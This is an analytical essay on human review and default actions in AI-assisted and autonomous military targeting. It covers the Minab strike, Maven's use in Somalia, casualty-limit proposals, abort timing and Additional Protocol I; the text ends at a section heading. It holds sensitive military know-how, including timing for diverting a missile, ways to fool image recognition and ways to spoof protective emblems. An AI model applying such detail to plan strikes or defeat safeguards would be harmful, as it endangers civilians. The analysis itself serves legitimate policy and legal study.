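In March 2026, former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for Minab, because people had supplied Maven with stale data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times much the same. He had no inside knowledge but thought the missile had almost certainly flown to coordinates somebody gave it. Maven does misidentify objects, and its accuracy was roughly 60 percent according to Pentagon data from 2024. But if Matviyuk is right, that weakness is irrelevant to Minab, because no program had to recognize the building.

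In Bloomberg's September account, officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

Both sides may be correct. Software can work exactly as its makers intended and still make a strike more likely if its users believe it performs a check that it does not. An analyst with only a paper file and an old photograph would know that nobody had checked the site recently, but the same photograph on a modern screen, next to live drone video, may give the impression that somebody had checked it.

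It is harder to tell whether the strike would have happened without AI. The military had classified the building as a target before Maven existed, and commanders wanted a large opening attack. Without the software, they might have struck the same base using the same database, or they might have had to settle for fewer targets and checked each one more closely. The investigators could reduce this uncertainty by establishing whether Maven or Claude raised the site's priority, and whether the people who approved the strike opened the underlying images.

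### Maven in Somalia

Before the Iran war, the US military used Maven in Somalia, where it arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi (2026) examined this early use in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. He found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided, so researchers have to use the date it arrived as a proxy for its use. Comparing the periods before and after that date can show that harm rose, but not which strikes the software influenced. Other things also changed at about the same time, as they did in Afghanistan after 2009.

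The most important of these was a change in the strike rules. Earlier in 2017, the Trump administration had allowed Africa Command to attack anyone it considered a member of the militant group al-Shabab, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. Previously, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. The new rules also required less vetting by other agencies. The military carried out 47 strikes in 2018 and 27 in roughly the first three months of 2019. More strikes under looser rules could have killed more civilians with or without Maven.

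From spring to November 2017, US forces in Somalia had the looser rules but not the software, so those months offer a partial test. If civilian deaths per strike rose in the spring and then stayed level, the rules would be the more likely cause. If they rose again after December, Maven would be a more plausible cause. But there were so few strikes that one very deadly attack could change the result.

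The casualty figures are also disputed. By early 2020, Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimated far more, as The Intercept (2020) reported. The two were Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who died on 1 April 2018 in a drone strike on the pickup truck that had given them a lift.

The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that a special operations task force watched live video of people getting into the truck. Its members logged when each "adult male" got in or out and where he walked, but they mistook the woman and child for a man. The Pentagon's inquiry found that some of the personnel were inexperienced but concluded that they had followed standard procedures. Whatever part software played, people who were watching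 closely still failed to identify two civilians.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and badly wounded a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If the vehicle had been carrying fighters towards the raid, detecting it could have saved American lives. But the detection did not identify the people inside. Better detection can therefore leave commanders with more ambiguous strikes to decide on in the middle of a fight.

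A US military spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). If so, the military can't refute Shabibi's finding with its own figures or show that Maven protects civilians.

### Whether faster analysis can give reviewers more time

Supporters of targeting software argue that it could improve review, because analysts who spend less time collecting and sorting information can spend more time checking it. Kurilla says that AI turns hundreds of thousands of data points into something more coherent. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) accepts that human oversight can't continue in its present form at machine speed. He wants governments to redesign it, agree now on which judgments must be left to humans,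 and use the same technology to improve oversight.

Whether reviewers get more time depends on how many extra targets the force attacks. In an invented example, a staff has 400 working hours a day to divide between preparing and reviewing targets, and software cuts preparation from three hours per target to 15 minutes.

| | Targets a day | Preparation for each | Time left to review each |
|---|---|---|---|
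| Without software | 100 | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| With software | 100 | 15 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| With software | 320 | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| With software | 1,000 | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |

This force could more than triple its strikes and still review each one for as long as before. If it struck ten times as many targets, it would lose most of the review time per strike, even though the software worked perfectly. Kurilla's account suggests that the US military has mostly used the gain to attack more targets, since he says that data analytics and later AI allowed a dramatic increase in strikes. A commander may have good reasons to use the saved time that way, such as destroying missile launchers before they fire, but the software does not require it.

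Software can also help by finding the records that most need review. Some targeting experts want programs to compare military databases with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. The Minab school had its own website, so even a simple comparison might have flagged it. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir built new tools after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

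In an invented example, a database holds 10,000 fixed sites, of which 50 have become schools, clinics or homes. A program flags 90 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Reviewers would have about 540 records to examine. If each record took half an hour, ten people working ten hours a day would need less than three days, compared with 50 days for the whole database. The program would still miss five of the civilian sites, and reviewers might trust those records more because they had passed the check.

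This is a strong argument for using software to check for civilians, particularly at fixed sites where there are weeks to prepare. The argument holds only if someone must resolve each warning before the strike goes ahead. The alerts in the Iran target records already provided part of this check, but commanders set them aside.

A force could test the argument in an exercise by hiding outdated records of known schools and clinics in practice target lists. Some teams would use the software and others the older tools. Each team would work through a list of 100 targets and another of 1,000 in the same number of hours. If the software helps, teams using it should catch more of the hidden sites without rejecting more genuine military ones. Comparing results from the two lists would show how quickly that advantage disappears as the number of targets grows.

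Evidence from real wars would require better records. The military would have to note which strikes used AI, how long each reviewer had the file open, which warnings appeared and who dismissed them. Analysts could then compare the number of civilians staff expected with the number who were there, for similar targets with and without the software. They would also need records of the strikes reviewers refused.

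## What the weapon does when no answer comes

Even a force with plenty of reviewers will leave some referrals unanswered, because an enemy can jam the radio and a reviewer may be busy with another strike. The weapon or its crew then takes the default action, which can be to hold fire, keep watching, act within a pre-set limit on civilian harm, or continue the attack as planned. Each default puts different people at risk.

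### Who bears the cost

If the default is to hold fire, the enemy commander's car reaches the city and any civilians in the car survive. The soldiers and civilians he goes on to attack are harmed instead, and people in the city may be too if the next chance to strike him comes in a crowded street. In the bus case, holding fire does very little harm. The bus is in the blast radius for less than nine seconds, and if the enemy vehicle stays parked, the crew can start again once the road is clear.

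Watching is better still for the bus, because the crew sees when the bus has gone. For the car, watching means following it after the chance to strike has passed. An uncrewed aircraft can follow the car into the city without risking a pilot, but more people will be around the target at each stop, and another unit has to do without the aircraft. Watching also ends when fuel runs low, so designers need a second default for that moment.

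If the weapon has a pre-set limit on civilian deaths, whether it fires depends on how many civilians it counts. Suppose a commander has accepted up to two civilian deaths for this target, and the weapon counts anyone unidentified as a civilian. If the car has three unidentified passengers, the weapon holds fire. If it has one, the weapon fires, and that passenger may die because no answer came. A bus carrying 30 children would put the strike far over the limit, but only if the weapon detects the bus.

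If the weapon continues the attack, civilians suffer most of the harm. The missile kills whoever is in the commander's car, and it hits the bus if the plan assumed an empty road. The crew referred the strike because it was unsure, and getting no answer has not made it any surer. With the figures used earlier, firing by default was worthwhile at 95 percent certainty but not at 80 percent.

### Zając's three proposals

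Zając wants humans to judge proportionality before launch, so that less depends on a human answering during the attack. He first proposes using autonomous weapons where there are no civilians. He thinks this covers almost all air combat, most naval combat, and some land areas such as deserts, jungles and fortified zones. Commanders could also mark out an area and a period in which they expect no civilians.

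The legal scholar Rieke Arendt reaches a similar rule in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015). She accepts that staff could assign values to targets and civilian objects in advance. But she argues that if nobody can quantify the final weighing of harm against advantage, an autonomous weapon may make only attacks that are unlikely to harm civilians. Either rule protects the bus as long as the area really is empty, but a desert with a road through it may not be.

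Zając's second proposal is for strikes on a specific target. A commander sets a limit on acceptable civilian harm before sending out the weapon. Near the target, the weapon estimates the collateral damage itself and attacks only if the estimate is within the limit. Zając thinks the commander's judgment usually stays valid for hours, perhaps a day, depending on the target. A railway line that supplies the enemy will probably matter just as much tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. He also sees an advantage over human pilots, who may lower the estimate to fit the limit because they want the strike to go ahead.

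His third proposal, the "price tag", covers a whole class of targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying, say, one tank in one sector of the front. Zając argues that losing a tank almost always weakens the enemy by some minimum amount. The weapon cannot determine whether a particular tank is also blocking an offensive, so the limit should ignore that extra advantage, which would make the weapon more cautious than a soldier who knew the plan.

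The minimum advantage disappears if the enemy is about to surrender or the crew has abandoned the tank. Zając expects that weapons would often fail to recognize abandoned vehicles, and he wants commanders to account for such mistakes when they decide whether to use the weapon.

Zając would still have the weapon contact a commander whenever it can. A link too weak for remote control might still carry short messages, and staff could also use it to update the target's value during the mission. When poor communications or fast fighting prevent this, the weapon would fall back on the pre-set limit.

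If the target loses its value while the weapon is out of contact, the weapon may follow outdated instructions and carry out a disproportionate strike. Zając replies that the same can happen to a pilot or a submarine crew out of radio contact, and that the weapon's strike would be no more criminal than theirs. This is a good answer about blame, but it does not show that the risk is equally large. A force might send out far more autonomous weapons than it has submarines, and each could be acting on old instructions.

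The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof sets a stricter condition in an earlier post on Völkerrechtsblog. A commander may lawfully authorize an autonomous weapon after determining that anything it might do within a defined area and a limited time would be proportionate. Her example is the Israeli Harpy, which finds and destroys enemy radars. Whoever launches it doesn't know which radar it will hit, but does know the type of target, the area and the period. She would generally not allow long-range unsupervised missions or missions in unknown territory. Her test covers the worst the weapon could do, so a commander would have to consider the school bus before launch even if buses rarely use the road.

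### Objections to fixing a value in advance

Zając answers three critics of assigning values to targets in advance. Marcus Wagner wrote that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar installation "at a particular moment" is worth. Zając agrees that nobody can do this before knowing which war or battle the radar will be used in, but he thinks commanders can often judge the value of destroying it an hour or several hours ahead. Otherwise, he argues, they could not use artillery or torpedoes, which also take time to reach their targets.

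The comparison with artillery is only partly convincing. A shell lands within a minute or two, and an observer may be watching the target when the gun fires. The comparison shows that some delay is acceptable, but not that a value stays valid for several hours, let alone for the few days that Zając would keep a tank's value fixed.

Louise Doswald-Beck objected that one cannot say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody can arrive at an exact figure such as 241, but replies that people can still agree on the extremes, such as a hundred civilian deaths or one for a tank. However, the weapon needs a single limit, and commanders would have to set it somewhere in the disputed range between those extremes. They could avoid most of the dispute by using the lowest plausible figure, but the weapon would then attack fewer targets.

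Amoroso feared that price tags would reduce proportionality to counting. Zając replies that doctors use rules drawn up in advance for triage, and that officials used them to distribute Covid vaccines. Amoroso also argued that a careful estimate has to consider which civilians are at risk and what happens after the blast, for example when a power station fails. Zając would handle the later effects with his database of power stations and waterworks. He rejects Amoroso's view that children's lives should count for more than other civilians', because he thinks ranking civilians could make some groups seem acceptable to attack.

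The medical comparison supports consistency, but a doctor who follows a triage rule can see when a patient doesn't fit it. Zając accepts that a fixed formula would be too crude for major decisions and would have commanders judge important targets individually. He defends the price tag only for routine attacks on enemy equipment, where soldiers already make thousands of similar decisions.

Researchers writing for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI raise a different problem. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and a weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds turns this permission into an order. A soldier might spare an enemy who is asleep or obviously trying to go home, even though attacking him would be lawful. Lowering the weapon's limit on civilian harm would not make it spare him, because he is not a civilian.

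### What a limit does for the bus

Suppose the limit is two civilian deaths and the target is a tank beside a road. If the weapon detects the bus and estimates 30 deaths, it holds fire. If trees hide the bus, its estimate stays at zero and it attacks. It may also detect a vehicle but not see who is inside. It then uses the number of passengers staff set it to assume, so it would hold fire if that number were four but attack if it were one.

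The weapon also has to keep repeating the estimate until it can no longer stop the strike. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian program that identifies people and objects that operators are not allowed to target. When a targeted vehicle drives through a town, the assessment changes constantly with the vehicle's position and with who is nearby. Athena AI gives this information to an operator, whereas Zając's weapon would have to act on it without one.

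A change in military advantage is harder to detect, because the picture may look the same. If the crew has abandoned the tank, destroying it gains little, and even one civilian death may be excessive. The weapon still holds fire if it detects the bus, because 30 deaths would exceed the limit of two, but if it fails to detect the bus, it can kill everyone aboard. If a farmer is walking past, the weapon estimates one death and fires. An outdated limit is therefore most dangerous to small numbers of civilians.

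### Advance control directives

Besides setting a casualty limit, a commander can decide in advance what an autonomous system may do while people cannot reach it or react quickly enough. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes doing this through an advance control directive, modeled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

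The directive would describe the system, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also state who is responsible for each function and what the system must record. To prepare the directive, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers, with fast engagements slowed down enough for people to consider each decision. In the field, the system would compare what it detects with the scenarios in the directive, act as authorized, and send its records when contact returns.

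Such a directive could give the car and the bus different defaults. It might require a drone to follow the commander's car if no answer came within 35 seconds and to hold fire once the car entered the city. For the parked vehicle, it might forbid release unless 410 metres of road were clear in each direction. The commander who signed these rules could explain them afterwards, which is harder with a time-out that a manufacturer chose.

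Devitt thinks commanders must also take responsibility for what a system fails to do. She gives the example of an autonomous vessel that finds a stranded ship carrying Australian citizens. Helping them may reveal the vessel's position, but they may suffer if it does nothing. If a commander forgets to include such a case, they have still left the vessel with a default.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped in some settings, such as dementia care, but much research has failed to link them to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations cover enough of what might happen. She thinks the approach could work better for weapons because designers can limit their functions and a machine will not depart from what was agreed.

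That last quality is also a weakness. A doctor can notice that a directive doesn't fit the patient's condition, but a weapon may match the scene to the wrong scenario. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95 percent confidence in having found an enemy truck when it has detected cardboard wheels. She also compares a commander who signs without the relevant facts to a patient who has not given informed consent, and doubts that such a commander is truly responsible. Her chapter proposes a method but does not test it, so nobody yet knows whether directives would prevent wrongful strikes.

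### What an early decision protects

In *The Hour That Worked* (2026), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Burak Oktenli argues that deciding in advance protects human judgment from time pressure. His example is the US attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, in which bombers dropped 14 large bunker-busting bombs in about 25 minutes. Planners had already chosen the weapon for each site and how many to drop, so the crews did not have to.

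Oktenli distinguishes this from delegation in the strict sense, where a commander on the spot may decide whether to use force within set rules. In both cases, people make the main judgment before the operation, with time to think. He also wants an "inspectable point" at which others can see who approved the force and whether anyone checked the data. Allies need such a point too, because NATO countries can use a "red card" to refuse to take part in a strike only if their representative has time to examine it.

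He contrasts the 2025 attack with the opening of the 2026 war. In his view, faster targeting removed the time when someone would have checked the data on the Minab school. He concedes that a few closely watched bunkers are easier to strike accurately than a thousand targets, and that no military can script every operation. He claims only that every operation should keep a point at which someone must validate the data.

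The reporting on Minab supports that requirement better than it supports his explanation. Commanders reportedly set aside warnings about old records on lists prepared in advance, so they decided early but without the check. Early checks also protect the bus much less than the school. A school that staff identify a week before the attack will still be there on the day, but a bus may be on a road that was empty when they checked.

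### A weapon that calls off its own attack

Refusal means that a weapon detects something it must not hit and cancels an attack a human has ordered. In an early example from *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), a missile is flying towards what seems to be a man planting a roadside bomb, detects that the figure is a toddler playing marbles, and aborts. No commander has to answer, so refusal can work when the weapon is out of contact.

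Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a deliberately simple version. People would choose the target as they do now. The weapon would carry a fixed list of what it may not attack, such as anything marked with the Red Cross symbol, protected sites and people surrendering. If any of these appeared unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon would switch to a failsafe action instead of carrying out the order.

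Arkin's ethical governor is meant to determine whether an attack is permissible, including whether the civilian harm is proportionate. Galliott and Scholz think this leaves more room for fatal errors than their own proposal, a machine that recognizes only what is forbidden. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) adds that a machine that judges permissibility may not satisfy the legal requirement for human judgment. Galliott and Scholz's machine leaves that judgment to people because it can only stop a strike.

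The bus is a difficult case for this design because it carries no protective symbol. Designers would have to add buses, or civilians in general, to the list, and the weapon would have to recognize them from above in poor light, which is much harder than recognizing a large red cross.

#### False alarms

A weapon that refuses too readily will let many lawful targets go. In an invented example, a force makes 1,000 attacks, and civilians are in the blast radius in 14 of them. The weapons detect civilians in 90 percent of those cases but also wrongly report civilians in 5 percent of the other attacks. They will call off about 13 attacks rightly and 49 wrongly, so about four in five refusals are mistakes. They will also miss the civilians in about one attack.

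Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the force can try again. If the target is a bridge, the force loses some missiles and time to the 49 false alarms, but if the targets are fleeing cars, most of the 49 may escape. Commanders who see many false alarms may also switch the function off, which would remove the protection in the 13 other cases. A force could require less certainty for refusal at fixed targets than at fleeting ones, but people near the fleeting targets would then get less protection.

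#### An enemy who exploits the rule

Fighters might paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the law forbids, and that investigators could compare the symbol with the Red Cross's own list of sites. They also limit refusal to unexpected objects, so if staff already know about the false symbol, they can mark it as expected and the attack goes ahead. This exception makes the rule harder to exploit, but it means a mistake by staff can switch off the weapon's protection for a real hospital.

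An enemy could also try to fool the image recognition. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put markings that looked like ordinary wear on stop signs, and a program read every sign as a speed limit sign. Another team tested the altered signs on programs that first have to find a sign in the whole scene, and those programs recognized the signs every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that such tricks are hard to make work from every angle and distance, but they call for more research. They want countries to share the software and images openly so that others can find its weaknesses.

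Their replies mostly concern deception and don't deal with an enemy who parks beside a real school bus. If detecting any civilian stops the attack, the enemy has a reason to keep civilians close. A limit above zero weakens that incentive, but only because the weapon will then kill a few civilians to reach the target.

Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, suggest making protected places easier to verify. A hospital would send out a radar signal. The weapon would calculate the hospital's position, check it against a database of protected sites, and exchange a signal with an electronic tag at the hospital. If everything matched, the weapon would stop the attack and leave the area. If it could not reach the database, a human would decide the unclear case.

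A weapon out of contact cannot refer the strike to a human, so it still needs a default action. If it holds fire based on the radar signal alone, an enemy can gain protection by copying the signal, but if it disregards signals it cannot verify, it may hit the hospital.

Hinck and colleagues also describe a way to reverse the burden of proof. Manufacturers would put electronic tags in all hand-held weapons, and an autonomous weapon would treat people without a tag as protected, so children on a bus would need no symbol. But every country would have to take part and refit its existing weapons, and fighters would have a strong incentive to remove their tags.

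### Stopping a weapon after launch

Once a weapon is in flight, someone has to steer it away from civilians. With some guided bombs, the crew can move the aim point to open ground. A missile with a two-way link can send back pictures and receive a new aim point. Before the mission, planners can also choose a safe point, such as an empty field, and program the missile to fly there if it receives an abort command. All these methods stop working some time before impact, because the weapon needs time to turn.

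A simplified calculation shows how early that is. Assume a missile can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. In *t* seconds it can move its point of impact by ½ × 20 × *t*² metres, so it needs 3.2 seconds to move it 100 metres and 7.1 seconds to move it 500 metres. Assume also that an onboard program takes half a second to react, while a person takes six seconds, including the time to send the picture and the command.

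| Who detects the bus | Last moment to land 100 m away | Last moment to land 500 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the missile | 3.7 s before impact | 7.6 s before impact |
| Person using a two-way link | 9.2 s before impact | 13.1 s before impact |

In the earlier example, a crew that waited 10 seconds for approval and then fired at once would hit the bus. The bus enters the blast radius 3.6 seconds before impact, so a rule that aborts the strike when civilians are inside the radius would act too late, even with a program on board the missile. To divert the missile to a field 500 metres away, the person would have to abort while the bus was still about 190 metres from the target. Many vehicles at that distance will stop or turn off, so aborting that early brings more false alarms.

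#### What happened in four strikes

In April 1999 a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, and hit a passenger train. At least 12 civilians reportedly died. A casebook from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quotes General Wesley Clark's explanation that the pilot saw the train "with less than a second to go". The missile in the calculation could move its point of impact by only 10 metres in one second.

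A committee that reviewed the attack for the international tribunal on the former Yugoslavia allowed for more time. Giugni (2024) quotes its estimate that the person controlling the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. Someone who needed two of seven seconds to react could have moved the missile in the calculation by 250 metres, though a gliding bomb may turn much less sharply. The crew was also flying a fast aircraft and watching for threats. The committee noted that the train was on the bridge when the crew targeted the bridge a second time. A short flight time explains that second attack less well, because the crew could have chosen not to release the bomb.

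Two strikes in Syria are closer to the bus case. In July 2015, a strike near Idlib on a senior adviser in the Khorasan Group, a jihadist organization, killed three civilians whose vehicle appeared after the aircraft had released its weapon, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In September 2018, a civilian died near Al Sousah when his vehicle entered the target area after the weapon's release, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM). Neither account mentions an attempt to divert the weapon.

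A US military assessment in the archive of Airwars (2022) records a failed attempt to abort a strike. Three men entered the hazard area around the target, but the crew could not abort because it had already released the munition. The strike killed the three men and the target. The explosion was larger than expected, and the military concluded that at least one of the four had been carrying explosives.

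These cases show that people enter the blast radius during the last seconds. They cannot show how often diversion works, because a crew that steers a missile into a field has no civilian deaths to report. Armed forces could publish how many aborts they attempted and how many succeeded.

#### Loitering and lost links

A weapon that can circle over the target avoids some of this problem, because it can wait for the bus to pass and then dive. If the dive takes 8 seconds instead of a 25-second flight, a vehicle moving at 14 metres per second covers 112 metres in that time. With the 60-metre blast radius, the crew needs 172 metres of clear road in each direction instead of 410. During the dive, the limits on turning apply again.

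Loitering also helps with the fleeing car, since the weapon can follow it while the reviewer decides. But the weapon has to stop waiting while it still has enough fuel to reach a safe place. If it has 20 minutes of fuel and the safe place is three minutes away, it can wait at most 17 minutes. If its designers forget this limit, it may come down wherever it runs out of fuel.

An abort command needs a working link. If the link fails in flight, the weapon can follow one of two rules. It can continue unless it has received an order to stop, or divert unless it has received final approval. The second rule protects the bus better, but it lets an enemy protect any target by jamming the signal. Under the first rule, jamming prevents the operator from recalling the weapon, which puts the bus passengers at risk. A weapon that can abort the strike on its own offers some protection under either rule,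 if its sensors are good enough.

### When holding fire kills the people protected

Defensive weapons need a different default because they must act before the incoming missile hits. Devitt cites missile countermeasures as an example of a system that acts faster than a person could follow. Nobody has time to keep watching until the doubt is resolved, and a ship's crew may die if the weapon holds fire.

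In a hypothetical example, a ship detects an object 15 kilometres away and must fire before it comes within 3 kilometres. If the object flies at 900 metres per second, the crew has about 13 seconds to refer the decision and get an answer. At 250 metres per second, roughly the speed of an airliner, the crew has 48 seconds. The crew has the most time when the object might be an airliner, which is also when a reviewer could prevent the worst mistake. Some missiles fly just as slowly, so speed alone cannot identify the object.

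A commander could use these differences to set defaults. The system might fire without an answer at anything that approaches very fast and just above the sea, where no airliner flies. For a slow object at an airliner's height, it could alert a reviewer immediately, call the aircraft by radio and use most of the 48 seconds. If nobody answers, waiting endangers the ship's crew and firing endangers the possible passengers, so the commander has to decide before the voyage which risk to accept.

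The commander can also limit the automatic mode to times when an attack seems likely. This exposes far fewer passing aircraft to a possible error than leaving it on for a whole voyage, but the crew then depends on someone recognizing the danger in time to turn it on.

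## What law and policy require when there is no time to ask

The law of war has no separate rule for a strike that nobody could refer in time. A crew with five seconds to decide has the same duties as a staff with five days, although the staff may have to do more checking. Additional Protocol I sets out these duties in detail, mainly in Articles 50, 52 and 57.

### States outside the protocol

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. The treaty therefore did not bind the United States or Iran in their 2026 war. Customary law still bound both, because it applies even to states outside the treaty. It consists of rules that states follow in the belief that they are binding. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, write that the United States generally accepts the protocol's rules on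 distinction, proportionality and precautions as custom.

The United States long disputed one of these rules, the presumption that a person or object is civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained this rule until July 2023, when it was revised to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

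### Doubt about who or what is there

Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them for military action.

Suppose the crew following the enemy commander's car is sure he is inside but does not know who his passengers are. The crew must presume that the passengers are civilians. This does not forbid the strike, because the commander is a lawful target, but the passengers' expected deaths weigh against it. If the crew doubts that the commander is in the car, it must presume that everyone inside is a civilian, and it may not strike if the doubt is serious.

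The problem is slightly different when a drone cannot tell a school bus from an armoured vehicle, because Article 52(3) concerns the use of an object known to be normally civilian, and here nobody knows what the object is. Schmitt and Schauss consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out an attack on other kinds of object. If a bus that everyone recognises drives past a genuine target, neither presumption is needed, and the case depends on proportionality and the duty to stop an attack.

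Delay can also make a strike unlawful when the target is a civilian who has joined the fighting, because the law allows an attack on such a person only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging beside a road, perhaps to bury a bomb. If a crew refers the strike and the approval arrives ten minutes later, the person may be walking home. Even if the strike was lawful when the crew asked, it may no longer be. Lawyers disagree about how long the period of direct participation lasts, but they agree that it is unlawful to attack the person outside it.

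### Whether "feasible" excuses a decision made without asking

Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. Several states declared when they joined the protocol that "feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

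The article does not mention asking a superior. A crew is legally required to refer a strike only where doing so is a feasible way to check the target or reduce the harm. If the enemy has jammed the radio, or the car will reach the city before a reviewer is free, the crew can reasonably argue that asking was not feasible.

That argument excuses the crew for not asking, but it does not make the strike lawful. The same article requires the crew to refrain from an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and neither that duty nor the presumption of civilian status is limited by the word "feasible". A crew that could not resolve its doubt must decide while still in doubt, and holding fire is nearly always feasible.

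The definition allows a commander to weigh military considerations, such as the risk that an important target will escape during two more minutes of checking. A force therefore does not have to keep looking until the target has gone. These considerations affect how much checking the law requires, but they do not justify treating an unidentified passenger as a fighter.

The duty to verify requires the crew to check the target rather than consult someone else. A reviewer who has only the crew's blurred picture adds no verification, so the crew probably breaks no rule by not consulting them. If a second aircraft could check the road in ten seconds, the crew should use it, even if a general has already approved the strike.

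The law is less clear when a force's own choices made referral impossible. A force that assigned only one reviewer, when a second would have cut the wait to seconds, can truthfully say that its crews had no time to ask. Armed forces can point out that the law does not require any particular number of staff or drones, and that poorer states would otherwise break it by being poor. But Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and the duties in 57(2)(a) fall on planners as well as crews. A planner who knew that most referrals would go unanswered while trained reviewers were doing other work would have trouble showing that nothing more was feasible. The excuse of having no time is weakest for fixed targets such as the school at Minab, which staff could have checked weeks earlier.

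### When the facts change after approval

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, this duty mainly concerns the people who carry out the attack. If headquarters has approved a strike on a parked vehicle and the crew then sees a bus carrying children approaching, the crew must hold fire on its own authority unless the target is important enough to justify the children's deaths. A single parked vehicle would almost never be that important. The earlier approval is no defence, because the reviewer gave it when the road was empty.

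Suspending the attack would cause only a short delay here, because the bus soon drives on. The same duty applies to the fleeing car when it turns into a crowded street or the driver picks up a hitchhiker. The crew then has to judge proportionality again. It may refer that decision, but it cannot rely on its earlier judgment while it waits.

After a weapon is released, the crew's duty depends on what the weapon can still do. A crew that first sees a bus four seconds before impact is probably too late to divert the missile, and the law does not require a crew to do what is impossible. Investigators would then look at whether the crew should have checked the road before firing.

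The words "becomes apparent" in the rule on cancelling attacks leave a gap because they do not specify who has to notice. If nobody is watching the target, nothing becomes apparent, and a force could exploit this by choosing weapons it cannot recall. Yet the rule can hardly require every weapon to have an abort function, since armies have continued to use artillery shells, which cannot be recalled. The duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons closes part of the gap. If buses use the road and a missile with a two-way link is available, planners have a strong legal reason to choose it over one that cannot be called off after launch.

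### How certain an attacker must be

Schmitt and Schauss reject a literal reading of the presumptions of civilian status, which would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, because states have never fought that way. They quote the Pentagon's manual, which says that the importance of winning often justifies acting on limited information in ways that would be unreasonable outside war. But they agree that at some point there is too much doubt to attack.

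They do not say where that point is, and do not assess standards such as "more likely than not" or "positive identification". They argue that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the whole situation, which a reasonable commander has to judge. The same video might justify a strike on a missile launcher about to fire but not on a parked supply truck.

The decision rule used earlier shows how much this could matter. If a justified strike counts as a gain of 1 and a wrongful one as a loss of 10, firing without asking is better than holding fire only when the strike is more than 91 percent certain to be justified. If the target is five times as valuable, the threshold falls to 67 percent. If the target keeps its original value but a wrongful strike would do three times the harm, the threshold rises to 97 percent. Schmitt and Schauss express their own approach in formulae but warn against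 treating targeting as a mechanical calculation.

Their approach describes well how commanders think, and it treats a doubtful strike on a junior fighter differently from one on a missile launcher. It is also easiest to misuse under time pressure, because an unconfirmed threat, like the supposed car bomb in Kabul, leads staff to demand less certainty.

The legal scholar Adil Haque argues for a stricter proportionality rule, under which soldiers should withhold an attack unless it is clearly proportionate. This rule would forbid most attacks for which reasonable people disagree about whether the expected deaths are excessive. Armed forces would have to forgo some lawful attacks, and an enemy who knew of the rule could exploit it by staying near civilians. But a crew would know what to do when nobody answers, because the rule requires them to hold fire unless the strike is clearly proportionate.

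International criminal law is almost the reverse of Haque's rule. The statute of the International Criminal Court punishes an attack for disproportionate harm only if the harm was "clearly excessive". If an attack is neither clearly proportionate nor clearly excessive, Haque would have the crew hold fire, but a crew that fired would be unlikely to face trial. Many referred strikes are probably of this kind, because clear cases seldom need referring.

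Haque's rule is less helpful to the ship's crew, who are unsure what an aircraft is and may be killed if they hold fire. In that case, a standard that varies with the danger seems unavoidable.

### Whether a human must decide at the moment of attack

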